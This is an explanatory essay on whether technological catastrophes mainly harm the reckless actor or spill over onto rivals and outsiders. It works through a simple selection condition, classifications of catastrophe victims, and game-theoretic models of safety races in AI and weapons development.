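# Whether technological catastrophes harm only the reckless actor or everyone

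## Who is harmed, and how damage spreads

A technological catastrophe is an accident in which something people built, such as a chemical plant, a reactor, a weapon or software, causes death or loss on a large scale. Some of these accidents ruin the organisation that caused them and leave everyone else largely unaffected. Others mainly hurt people nearby, and a few kinds could harm people across the whole world.

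Whether an accident harms only the reckless actor or everyone matters for a hopeful argument about dangerous technology. Suppose several firms, laboratories or states are developing the same technology. The reckless ones accept a higher chance of an accident in exchange for faster progress, while the prudent ones give up some speed to lower that chance. The argument is that the reckless will eventually have accidents and ruin themselves. Only the prudent will then be left in the field, and nobody will have had to persuade or regulate anyone.

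In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) imagined many worlds on which a species discovers science and soon builds "world-altering contrivances". Some of these civilisations place limits on what anyone may do, and they survive, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish. David Brin, in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), recalls that Sagan started from nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight, and generalised to every species that fails to cure itself of aggression. Brin adds that the idea helped astronomers explain why nobody has heard from the many civilisations that optimistic estimates put in the galaxy.

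Nobody has observed a case, so Sagan's version remains speculation. Its logic works, though, because planets are far apart. When one civilisation destroys itself, its neighbours lose nothing. (The prudent inhabitants of a reckless planet die along with the rest, which already hints at the trouble.)

Firms and states on a single planet have no such distance between them. An accident shifts the balance of resources towards prudent actors only if the fraction of its resources that the reckless actor loses (its own loss, d) is larger than the fraction that each rival loses (the spillover loss, b). If an accident destroys half of everyone's resources, the reckless actor still holds the same share of the total. If it destroys everyone, no prudent actors remain to benefit. Even when d is larger than b, prudent actors gain overall only if the difference is large enough to outweigh any lead the reckless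 actor gained between accidents.

### Where the harm lands

An accident can harm the actor, meaning the firm, laboratory or state whose choices caused it. It can also harm rivals, who compete with the actor for the same market, lead or power, and outsiders, the people and organisations that don't compete with the actor, such as neighbours, customers and later generations.

Harm to rivals is the hardest to predict. When a factory burns down, competing firms may pick up its customers and come out ahead, so the spillover loss is negative. But if the fire frightens customers or regulators away from the whole technology, competitors lose too. Harm to outsiders does not enter the comparison between d and b. An accident can kill thousands of people without changing any firm's competitive position, unless the actor has to pay for the harm.

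An accident that stays near its source can still harm mostly people who did not cause it. A cloud of toxic gas may disperse within a few kilometres, but most of the people in that area are neighbours, as they were at Bhopal in 1984.

An accident can also harm outsiders financially, even without a toxic cloud. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course retells an incident from *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of high-risk technologies. In 1980, a janitor at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia caught his shirt on a circuit breaker handle and cut the power to the control rod mechanism. The reactor shut down automatically, and the shutdown cost consumers several hundred thousand dollars. According to the review, nuclear companies knew they could pass most of the cost of an accident on to ratepayers, who are outsiders in the terms used here.

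### How damage travels

Damage gets from the actor to other people by five main routes, and one accident can take several of them at once.

Some damage weakens with distance. The heat of a refinery fire can kill people at the fence but harm no one a few streets away. Most of the damage usually falls on the actor's own employees and equipment, and then on the neighbours. A rival in another city loses nothing, so the claim that catastrophes harm only the reckless actor is most likely to hold for this kind of damage.

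Wind or water can carry damage much further, and in one direction more than another. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954 at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes was inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused many deaths, though historians dispute the number. Careful siting gives only limited protection. The *Book Review* points out that a large nuclear plant needs a river, a lake or the sea for cooling, and that people gather in the same places. It adds that a builder can't count on any site in North America always being downwind of the nearby cities.

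Other substances spread through something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the ozone layer wherever they are released, and carbon dioxide likewise builds up in the atmosphere wherever it is emitted. A firm that emits such a gas is exposed to the result about as much as a firm that does not. Own loss and spillover loss are then close to equal, apart from differences in how well each firm can cope.

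A fourth kind of damage copies itself, as a virus or a computer worm does. The amount that first escapes hardly matters, because each copy can make more, and distance at best delays the damage. Designers can sometimes choose whether a technology is able to do this. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists ways to keep microscopic robots from overrunning the planet by accident: leaving out self-replication, making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, confining them to sealed environments, or building them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Bostrom doubted that everyone would take such care, since military uses might carry serious accident risks. So an actor may be able to limit how far its accidents spread, but a reckless actor is the least likely to do so.

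Knowledge also spreads by copying. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a modified mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans. The researchers soon published their work, and after that, containing the virus in their laboratory could not stop the knowledge from spreading.

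Finally, damage can spread through the services that organizations depend on. A cyberattack that stops a power plant can also stop mines and hospitals whose owners had no dealings with whoever caused the trouble. The reckless actor's rivals are often exposed because firms in one industry tend to share suppliers and infrastructure, so even a careful competitor may have to shut down within the same hour.

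### Selection, deterrence and learning

Disasters can make a group of actors safer in three different ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Selection changes the mix of actors when some of them shrink or disappear. If careless firms go bankrupt and careful ones do not, the average firm becomes more careful, even if no firm changes its behaviour or understands what went wrong. Newcomers can undo this effect. Danzig (2018) warned in *Technology roulette*, a study of militaries competing for technological superiority, that powerful technologies spread to actors whose safety standards may be weaker. New reckless actors may enter a field faster than accidents remove existing ones.

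Deterrence means that an actor takes care because it foresees its own loss. Much of the case for legal liability rests on it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before it releases a system. Unlike selection, deterrence does not depend on how the actor's rivals fare. Even a disaster that kills everyone should deter the actor a little, since it would die too, but only a little, because the actor weighs its own loss and that is a tiny share of the total harm. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil remarked that destroying the world is bad for the person who does it, but that this person does not feel the full harm of killing eight billion people and ending all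 future civilisation.

Deterrence works only if somebody foresees the loss, while selection also works on unforeseen accidents. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, could not be deterred by a reaction they did not know about.

Both mechanisms weaken when the harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Nielsen observes that markets tend to supply too little safety when third parties or the public bear the harm, as with polluted rivers or fire, and when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos. He expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to have a worse version of this problem. Much of the harm would be a side effect of collective progress that nobody could attribute to any single actor, so no single actor would have to pay for it.

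Survivors can also learn from other people's disasters and change what they do. Bostrom argues that people developed their attitudes to risk this way, by trial and error, over a long run of plagues, wars and industrial accidents that includes Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such experience can lead to heavy spending on prevention. Nielsen gives a figure of more than $300 billion a year for fire safety in the United States as of 2014, including building materials, alarms, inspection and compliance with the fire code. No city waited for fires to put careless builders out of business, and doing so would have endangered their neighbours, because fire spreads from house to house.

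People can learn from a disaster no matter who suffered the loss, as long as somebody survives, so learning reveals little about whether reckless actors suffer for their recklessness. The subject here is selection and deterrence, and learning matters mostly as a competing explanation. When an industry becomes safer after a catastrophe, the reckless firms may have gone out of business, or the disaster may have frightened everyone into better habits.

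### Three existing classifications

According to the *Book Review*, Perrow sorted accident victims into four groups by their relation to the system that failed. First-party victims are the operators, including other workers on the site. Second-party victims use the system or work around it without controlling it, like passengers on a ship or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom toxic chemicals or radiation can harm even though they got no benefit from the activity. Perrow left out everyday pollution because his subject was accidents.

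Perrow's four classes of victims differ in how far they have consented to the risk. An operator has in some sense accepted it, though Perrow allowed that an unemployed person may not feel free to turn down a dangerous job. A bystander has not accepted it, and cannot realistically avoid it by living elsewhere, because most large cities have airports and reactors nearby. The fourth class is people not yet born, and Perrow argued that societies should not use systems that endanger them, including nuclear power (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). Notes by CAIDA, an internet research centre, apply the four classes to computer networks, where many users do not know that they are running a risk.

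Perrow's first class of victims consists of a system's operators. The review judges that accidents at American nuclear plants had, as far as anyone knew, only victims of this class, and very few of them. But operators are employees who rarely decide how much risk to run, so harm to them is usually not harm to the person who took the risk. The company's own loss is limited to compensation, lost output and repairs, which may be much less than the worker's loss.

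Bostrom's grid from 2002 ignores the victims' relation to the system and counts how many people are at risk and how badly. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable, when people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, when the disaster kills them or cripples their prospects for good. His examples fill six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
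| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

In Bostrom's scheme, an existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. The same event can fall into different categories for different people. Bostrom writes that a conventional world war is endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the individuals and persecuted groups caught in it. The hopeful argument depends on similarly uneven accidents, which are terminal for the reckless actor but endurable for all its competitors.

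A later version of the grid, from a 2008 book Bostrom co-edited, added a "transgenerational" level of scope. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, explains that this level covers everyone alive now and every generation that could follow. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that personal, local and global describe a risk's extent in space, while the new level describes its extent in time. The objection seems right. A poison that harms the children and grandchildren of a single town is narrow in space but long in time. Perrow's fourth class covers this kind of harm, but a scale that puts space and time on one axis has no obvious place for it.

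Neither scheme explains why some hazards reach everyone and others do not. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) addresses this question by describing a global catastrophe as a combination of three things: the failure of a critical system that people need to survive, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. For example, the impact of a large asteroid that nobody can deflect would raise dust that circles the globe and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply. If the dust did not spread, the crop failure would stay regional and fall far short of a global catastrophe.

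Avin and colleagues sort the mechanisms that spread damage into three groups: replicators, natural global scale, and anthropogenic networks, meaning the connections that humans have built. These mechanisms reinforce one another. A pathogen, which is a replicator, becomes far more dangerous when it can spread through a network of airports. Sorting hazards by mechanism also shows which ones share a remedy. An asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help against any of them.

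The scheme maps hypothetical scenarios but does not estimate how likely each one is. Because it covers only damage that could reach most of humanity, it has no category for harm that fades with distance. Avin and colleagues describe the Fukushima nuclear accident as "of local scope", which is fair as a description of how far the damage spread but does not show how the loss was divided between the plant's owner and the people around it. None of the three classifications has a category for rivals, although the hopeful argument depends on what happens to them.

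## Theory: when disasters favour the prudent

The condition below gives how much more an actor must lose from its own accidents than others lose from them before accidents shift a field towards prudence. It is simple arithmetic rather than a published result, though its parts have counterparts in evolutionary theory.

### The condition, step by step

In a simple model, one reckless actor competes with one prudent rival. As long as nothing goes wrong, the reckless actor's extra speed multiplies the ratio of its resources to the rival's by 1 + a in every period, which might be a year or a product generation. If a is 0.05, a ratio of 1 becomes 1.05 after one period and about 1.10 after two.

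In each period the reckless actor also has an accident with probability p. The accident leaves it with a fraction 1 − d of its resources and leaves the rival with 1 − b, which multiplies the ratio of the reckless actor's resources to the rival's by (1 − d)/(1 − b). If d is 0.60 and b is zero, the ratio falls to 40% of its former value.

Since these changes multiply, the way to average them over a long run is to add their logarithms. Each period adds ln(1 + a) to the logarithm of the ratio, and each accident subtracts ln[(1 − b)/(1 − d)]. Accidents happen in a fraction p of periods, so on average the prudent actor gains ground only if

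p × ln[(1 − b)/(1 − d)] > ln(1 + a)

The left side is what accidents cost the reckless actor in relative position, and the right side is what its speed earns.

Suppose a is 0.05, p is 0.10 and d is 0.60. The right side is 0.049. If rivals lose nothing, the left side is 0.092, so the prudent gain, and the reckless actor's relative size halves about every 16 periods. If each accident also destroys a fifth of rivals' resources (b = 0.20), the left side falls to 0.069. The prudent still gain, but the halving takes about 34 periods. Once b passes about 0.35, they stop gaining, even though the reckless actor still loses a much larger share of its resources in each accident. At b = 0.60, accidents do not change relative sizes, so the reckless actor grows 5 percent a period relative to its rivals, however often accidents happen.

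The condition also holds when there are several reckless actors. If one of them has an accident, every other actor, reckless or prudent, loses b, so the ratios among those others do not change.

Prudent actors have accidents too, so p must be the difference between the two accident rates. Suppose the reckless have an accident in 10 percent of periods and the prudent in 5 percent. If b is zero, so that no accident harms a rival, the left side is now 0.046, just under 0.049, and the reckless gain even though they have accidents twice as often.

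### Counterparts in evolutionary theory

*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* contains the closest published mathematics. It follows the carriers of a gene through a series of environmental catastrophes. Their number grows at a steady rate between catastrophes, and each catastrophe kills a share of them. The long-run growth rate is the steady rate plus the frequency of catastrophes times the logarithm of the surviving fraction. Taking the difference between this rate for the reckless and for the prudent gives the condition above. The biological model differs in that its catastrophes come from outside, and behaviour affects only how many carriers die in them.

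Evolutionary game theory covers the case in which b equals d. In its standard model, replicator dynamics, strategies with above-average payoffs spread at the expense of the others. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) proves that adding a constant to any column of the payoff table does not change the dynamics. A column lists what each strategy earns against one opponent, so the constant is a gain or loss shared by everyone who meets that opponent. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains that this shared term cancels when each strategy is compared with the average. A disaster that takes the same fraction from everybody therefore does not change the mix of actors, whether that fraction is 1 percent or 90 percent.

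The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change, helps separate selection from deterrence and learning. It splits the change in any trait's average into two parts, which *Price's equation made clear* calls selection and transmission. Selection is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, that is, how much actors with more of the trait outgrow the average. Transmission covers everything else, including changes within an actor or between an actor and its successor.

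For example, suppose a prudent and a reckless actor each hold 50 units, and ignore growth. An accident with d = 0.60 and b = 0 leaves the prudent actor with 50 units and the reckless one with 20, so selection raises the prudent share from 50 to 71 percent. If b is also 0.60, both end up with 20 units and the share stays at 50 percent. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* defines relative fitness as a parent's offspring count divided by the population's mean count, so an equal proportional loss cancels out. If the accident frightens the reckless actor into adopting its rival's safety rules, the whole field becomes prudent, but selection plays no part in that change.

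### Who has made the argument

Astronomers made this argument in the 1980s, well before Sagan's 1994 book. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes two versions. Michael Papagiannis expected natural selection among civilisations to spare only those that replace material growth with other goals, so that ethical and spiritual societies would fill the galaxy. Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations do not last long once they have apocalyptic weapons. Both versions assume that distance keeps b near zero. Sagan and Newman added a requirement that the hopeful argument usually omits: restraint within a surviving civilisation must extend to "every state and every individual", since a single exception could be fatal to the whole planet.

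*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that organisms tend to pollute their surroundings or outgrow their resources, so any species that lasts long enough to be noticeable across the galaxy must have found a way to avoid this. That may be true of the survivors, but it doesn't establish how many species will survive or whether any given one will.

A related proposal concerns growth rather than weapons. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that fast growth may be unsustainable on a galactic scale, so that expanding civilisations have collapsed or never spread. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) replies that countless civilisations have collapsed on Earth without permanently curbing the exponential growth of human population and energy use. This reply also bears on the hopeful argument, because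 local collapse evidently leaves room for new fast-growing societies, so a long record of failures need not produce a population of restrained ones.

Taleb and Sandis (2013) make the argument most clearly for firms and professions on Earth, in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. They complain that economists treat losses as incentives and overlook their role as filters. A bad driver shares the danger of the road, so he eventually leaves it and stops killing other people. A forecaster who bets his own money on bad forecasts goes bankrupt, while one with nothing at stake carries on. But the filter doesn't protect everyone, since the driver may kill several careful people before it removes him.

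### Harm to outsiders and harm to rivals

Harm to outsiders adds to d only if law or reputation makes the actor bear it. Suppose an explosion destroys a tenth of a firm's resources and causes its neighbours losses equal to half the firm's resources. If the neighbours bear their own losses, d is 0.10, the left side of the condition is only 0.011, and reckless firms do better than prudent ones. If a court makes the firm compensate the neighbours in full, d is 0.60 and prudent firms do better.

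Taleb and Sandis cite a rule of this kind from Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years ago, which condemned a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They note that later traditions allowed a payment of money instead, and they count lost reputation as a loss to the actor because it lowers future earnings. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, and losing reputation is a weak penalty when the harm is delayed or the culprit can shift the blame.

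Rivals may also lose a larger fraction in an accident (b) than the actor who caused it (d). If a government rescues the bank that started a crisis, for example, the bank might lose 10 percent while its competitors lose 30. The bank's size relative to each competitor then rises by 29 percent. When b exceeds d, every accident improves the reckless actor's relative position, even if recklessness doesn't make it faster between accidents. Taleb and Sandis warn against this arrangement, in which "those who make mistakes stay in the gene pool" while others drop out.

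The prudent can also gain relative to others and still lose heavily. If b is 0.20 in the worked example, their share increases, but they lose about 2 percent of their resources per period on average to accidents they did not cause. Unless they grow faster than that, their total resources shrink.

When an accident destroys everyone, d and b both equal 1, and the condition becomes undefined because it involves dividing zero by zero. This is Bostrom's global and terminal category. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) describe such an outcome as an absorbing barrier, a point from which a process cannot return. They show that small chances of ruin accumulate. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk ten thousand times has a 63 percent chance of ruin, and that chance approaches certainty as the exposures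 continue, unless the risk falls quickly enough over time. Their claim that genetically modified crops carry this sort of risk is contested, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

### Deterrence and selection in numbers

A foresighted actor can ask whether recklessness would leave it with more or fewer resources, which is a simpler question than whether it would gain on its rivals. In the example, recklessness adds 0.049 per period to the logarithm of the actor's own resources, and accidents subtract 0.092 on average. The actor's resources therefore grow about 4 percentage points a period more slowly than if it were prudent. The rivals' losses do not enter this calculation, as the last column of the table shows.

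| Spillover loss (b) | Reckless actor's relative size after one accident | Average change in its relative size per period | Average effect of recklessness on its own growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 of former | −4.2% | −4.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.50 of former | −2.0% | −4.2% |
| 0.35 | 0.62 of former | about 0 | −4.2% |
| 0.60 | unchanged | +5.0% | −4.2% |
| 0.80 | doubled | +12.5% | −4.2% |

The two mechanisms agree when rivals lose little, but diverge from about b = 0.35 upwards. At b = 0.60, an actor that understands the odds has good reason to be careful, even though selection favours carelessness. Shared harm can therefore deter actors that understand the danger without removing those that ignore it.

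Deterrence depends on what the actor believes. If it thinks an accident has a 5 percent chance per period when the true chance is 10 percent, it expects to lose 0.046 and gain 0.049, so it goes ahead. Errors of this size are easy to make when events are rare. Taleb and Sandis say that small errors of calibration can turn a probability of one in a million into one in fifty, and they mention the risks taken at Fukushima. In their account, exposure to loss soon restrains people who knowingly hide risks, but it removes people who honestly misjudge risks only after the loss arrives.

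The actor must also care about what it has rather than how far ahead it is. An actor that wants only to stay ahead of its rivals will apply the selection condition to itself, and will then count damage to them as a benefit. Models of technology races often assume that actors have a similar motive.

### What selection needs

Even when disasters favour the prudent, selection works only on differences that last. If a firm is reckless under one chief executive and careful under the next, shrinking the firm does little to reduce recklessness in the field. Recklessness can also outlast a firm, when the firm fails and the people who made its decisions move on. Taleb and Sandis estimate that investors in American shares ended up as much as two trillion dollars worse off between 2000 and 2010 than if they had held cash or treasury bills. Corporate managers received more than four hundred billion dollars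 in the same decade.

Prudent actors can also lose their advantage by imitating reckless ones. In the worked example, the average wait for an accident is ten periods, and until then the reckless actor looks more successful. A prudent rival that copies it during that time becomes reckless too, so it doesn't benefit when the accident comes. Taleb and colleagues raise a similar problem with speed in their discussion of crops. They argue that in traditional breeding a harmful variety dies out locally before it can spread, but that selection can keep up with only a limited rate of new variations.

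For disasters to favour the prudent, actors must also have something of their own to lose. In models where groups evolve sustainable habits, each group controls its own local resource, so a group that ruins its resource suffers for it. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) contrasts this with the atmosphere and the oceans, which all groups share. The paper argues that selection could produce planetary restraint if each society controlled a separate planet, but "we have only one patch".

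By the same reasoning, Waring and colleagues expect selection to act differently on countries and companies. Because a country is tied to its territory, selection should at least favour looking after resources at home, whereas a company can move, so selection should favour acquiring resources whatever the harm to others or to the future. As support, they show that carbon emissions rise with human development across countries and with revenue across large corporations. Those correlations fit the theory, but they would also appear without selection among groups if growth simply takes energy. They also concede that the models leave out foresight, and they cite global rules that have emerged anyway, such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting chemicals.

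*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* compares individuals who each face an independent risk with individuals who all face the same one. If the risks are independent, the chance that everyone has bad luck at once becomes vanishingly small as the population grows. Adding more individuals who behave alike gives no such protection against a shared shock.

Finally, selection for prudence needs enough time to finish before something else decides the outcome. Hanson's model of space colonisation assumes that whoever reaches an unoccupied star system first keeps it, so selection at the frontier favours colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. It does so even though, on average, only one of the ships a colony launches survives to found another colony. Papagiannis uses the same selection argument to predict peaceful civilisations, but Hanson predicts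 a race because his model rewards arriving first.

A loss of 60 percent does not eliminate an actor either. *Diversity Waves in Collapse-Driven Population Dynamics* models competing species that repeatedly collapse and regrow, so that none of them grows in the long run. Average populations were largest among species that both grew fast and kept a large fraction of their numbers through each collapse. Quick recovery is therefore an advantage in itself when many actors compete, and an accident-prone actor that rebuilds quickly may survive for a long time.

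### A field with only a handful of actors

Waring and colleagues estimate that the world has about 200 nations, which typically last about 250 years, and some 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. They therefore expect cultural evolution to run much faster among companies. But only a few companies or states may be able to develop a given dangerous technology, in which case the long-run average is a poor guide to what will happen.

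In the worked example with b = 0, the case most favourable to the prudent, a single reckless actor that starts level with its rivals has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten periods without an accident. If it does, it is 63 percent larger than a prudent rival. Its chance of being ahead is slightly higher after 20 periods than after ten, at 39 percent, because by then its extra growth can make up for one accident. The chance falls to 11 percent after 50 periods and 6 percent after 100. If a period is a year, the prudent can be fairly confident of winning only after half a century, much longer than the average company lasts.

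*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. For relative size in this example, the ratio is only 0.16 in the prudent actor's favour, and the accumulated trend takes about 41 periods to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated fluctuations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* points out that random fluctuations can drive a population extinct even when its average growth suggests it should persist. The same could happen to a prudent actor if it is small or suffers other misfortunes early.

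When there are several reckless actors, the leader is especially likely to be one of them. Suppose there are five, and their accidents are independent. After ten periods, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one has had no accident and is therefore larger than every prudent rival. Yet the five together hold on average about 12 percent less than five prudent actors would. Selection favours the prudent as a group, but if leading at that moment brings a decisive contract or a military advantage, their higher average later on may never matter.

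For a hazard that destroys everyone, the same five actors over the same ten periods create 50 separate chances of an accident. The probability that no accident occurs is about half of one percent.

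## Theory: what race models assume about who bears the disaster

The selection arithmetic treats each actor's recklessness as fixed. Formal models of technology races instead let actors choose how much risk to run, knowing that their rivals are choosing too, so they are mostly models of deterrence. In some models, only the actor that cut corners loses when a disaster happens, and in others everyone in the race does. Whether danger makes actors careful in a model depends largely on this assumption.

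### When only the reckless lose

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. Two developers work through W rounds towards a large prize and earn a smaller income along the way. Safe work costs a little and proceeds at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids the cost and proceeds at a higher speed, s, so a developer that is always unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. That developer has a probability p_r of a disaster, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned and takes nothing from its rival, so own loss (d) is 1 and spillover loss (b) is 0, the division most favourable to the hopeful argument.

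In a short race the prize matters far more than the income, which simplifies the payoffs. The table shows average earnings per round, where 1 is what each of two safe developers earns when they split the prize.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1 | about 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, which is why its payoff includes a factor of 2. It reaches the prize s times sooner, but keeps its winnings only if no disaster happens, which has probability 1 − p_r. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − p_r), that is, if p_r > 1 − 1/s.

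Safe work spreads only if p_r is higher than that. Han and colleagues model 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one if the safe row of the table has a larger sum than the unsafe row. That requires 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, everyone would be better off working safely once p_r, the probability that unsafe work ends in disaster, passes 33 percent. But safe work spreads only once p_r passes 78 percent. Between those thresholds, developers copy one another's unsafe work and all earn less as a result. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then wins. So even when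 a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, the risk does little to restrain a short race unless disaster is very likely.

Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the disaster takes a fraction of the safe developer's earnings, the spillover loss b. This hardly matters in a short race, because the safe developer has already lost the prize to its faster rival and has almost no earnings left to lose.

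In a long race, developers earn mainly from their income along the way, so a safe developer also has something to lose in a disaster. Suppose that nobody checks for unsafe work, and that some developers start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. With the income and safety cost in Han and colleagues' examples, these conditionally safe developers gain ground on unsafe ones once the probability of disaster, p_r, exceeds 25 percent if the disaster harms only the unsafe developer, or 50 percent if it ruins both sides.

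Han and colleagues count this extra recklessness as an improvement because, below 50 percent, unsafe developers earn more on average even after their disasters. But they measure welfare by the developers' own earnings, so the result would look different if the disasters also harmed outsiders.

### When everyone in the race loses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that a disaster sets every team's payoff to zero. A team receives 1 if it builds advanced AI first and avoids disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does so. Here e is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds losing to another.

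Suppose a rival is about to win with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A team that lets this happen expects a payoff of 0.8 × (1 − e), where e measures how much it minds the rival's success. If e is 0, the team expects 0.8 whoever wins, so it has no reason to hurry. If e is 0.5, it expects only 0.4 from losing, and would cut its own chance of avoiding disaster to just above 40 percent if it had to do so to win. If e is 1, losing is as bad as disaster, so the team would prefer any chance of a safe victory to losing. A shared disaster therefore deters an actor only to the extent that the actor considers it worse than a rival's success.

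Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied this question for races between states. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms share a disaster hazard, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slow pace.

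*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models enmity between two states that compete for a military or political advantage. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a powerful version of the technology that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states. In this model, enmity either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect on it. The paper gives the example of a new American weapon, which Russia might sacrifice safety to match but Britain probably would not.

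The risk also depends on the distance between the two states. A state that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, does not gamble, and the shared risk is lower than in a close race. A very hostile state that is slightly behind cuts corners because it has no other way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. By this logic, recklessness may come from an actor's position in the race, and an accident that sets a capable actor back could make it more reckless. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, in which recklessness is a lasting trait.

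Safer technology does not always reduce the total risk either. A state that learns to make a dangerous version safer may deploy it instead of the mild version it would otherwise have chosen. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and find that it can raise the total risk until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, after which further improvements reduce the risk.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every player brings a product to the contest and that the loosest restrictions anyone adopts determine the risk for all. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winning team's precautions determine the risk. In Polborn's model, each player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth v. Being stricter than the most reckless player does not reduce the risk and lowers a player's chance of winning, so stricter players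 relax their restrictions. In any stable outcome where players do not randomise, all players are equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player that values winning most.

Suppose N players compete, and let α measure how decisively technical strength picks the winner. Players stop loosening their restrictions only where another 1 percent of strength would cut everyone's chance of survival by at least

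α(N − 1)v / [N(N + v)] percent

If the value of winning is a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe (v = 0.1) and α is 10, this comes to 0.24 percent for two players and 0.16 percent for five. When v is small, the danger is greatest with two players, because a slight gain in strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are more. If the contest is decisive enough, even prudent players drop all their restrictions, however little they value winning, and they do so before any accident in which their prudence could have benefited them.

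### Whether a larger shared disaster restrains anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a disaster, however severe, would not frighten everyone into stopping. In a simplified example, two actors race to deploy a technology. The first to deploy gains 100 if all goes well, and the other gets nothing. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which each loses 1,000. An actor that deploys first expects a gain of 80 and a loss of 200, or −120 in all. If it waits while its rival deploys, it expects −200, so it does better to deploy first.

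The actor therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Doubling the harm from the disaster doesn't change the decision, because the harm enters both sums equally and cancels out. (Shared losses drop out of the selection condition similarly.) Tan calls the range of conditions under which actors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It widens as the disaster gets worse, because deployment carries an expected loss in more cases while the pressure to deploy stays the same. He expects the race to continue after smaller disasters, often called warning shots, because the prize is still there.

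The cancellation depends on the risk being the same whoever goes first. If the rival were more careful, so that its deployment carried a 10 percent risk, the actor would expect to lose 100 by waiting and 120 by deploying, so it would wait. It would also wait for any other disaster with a loss above 800, so a larger disaster does restrain the actor when its rival is more careful.

The cancellation also depends on the rival deploying regardless. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two actors decide before the race begins whether to cooperate on safe development. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the example, likewise, both actors can expect a payoff of zero by holding back, while one that deployed alone would expect to lose 120, and a worse disaster would make deploying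 alone even less attractive. Tan replies that in a race already under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about whether an actor believes its own restraint would change what its rival does.

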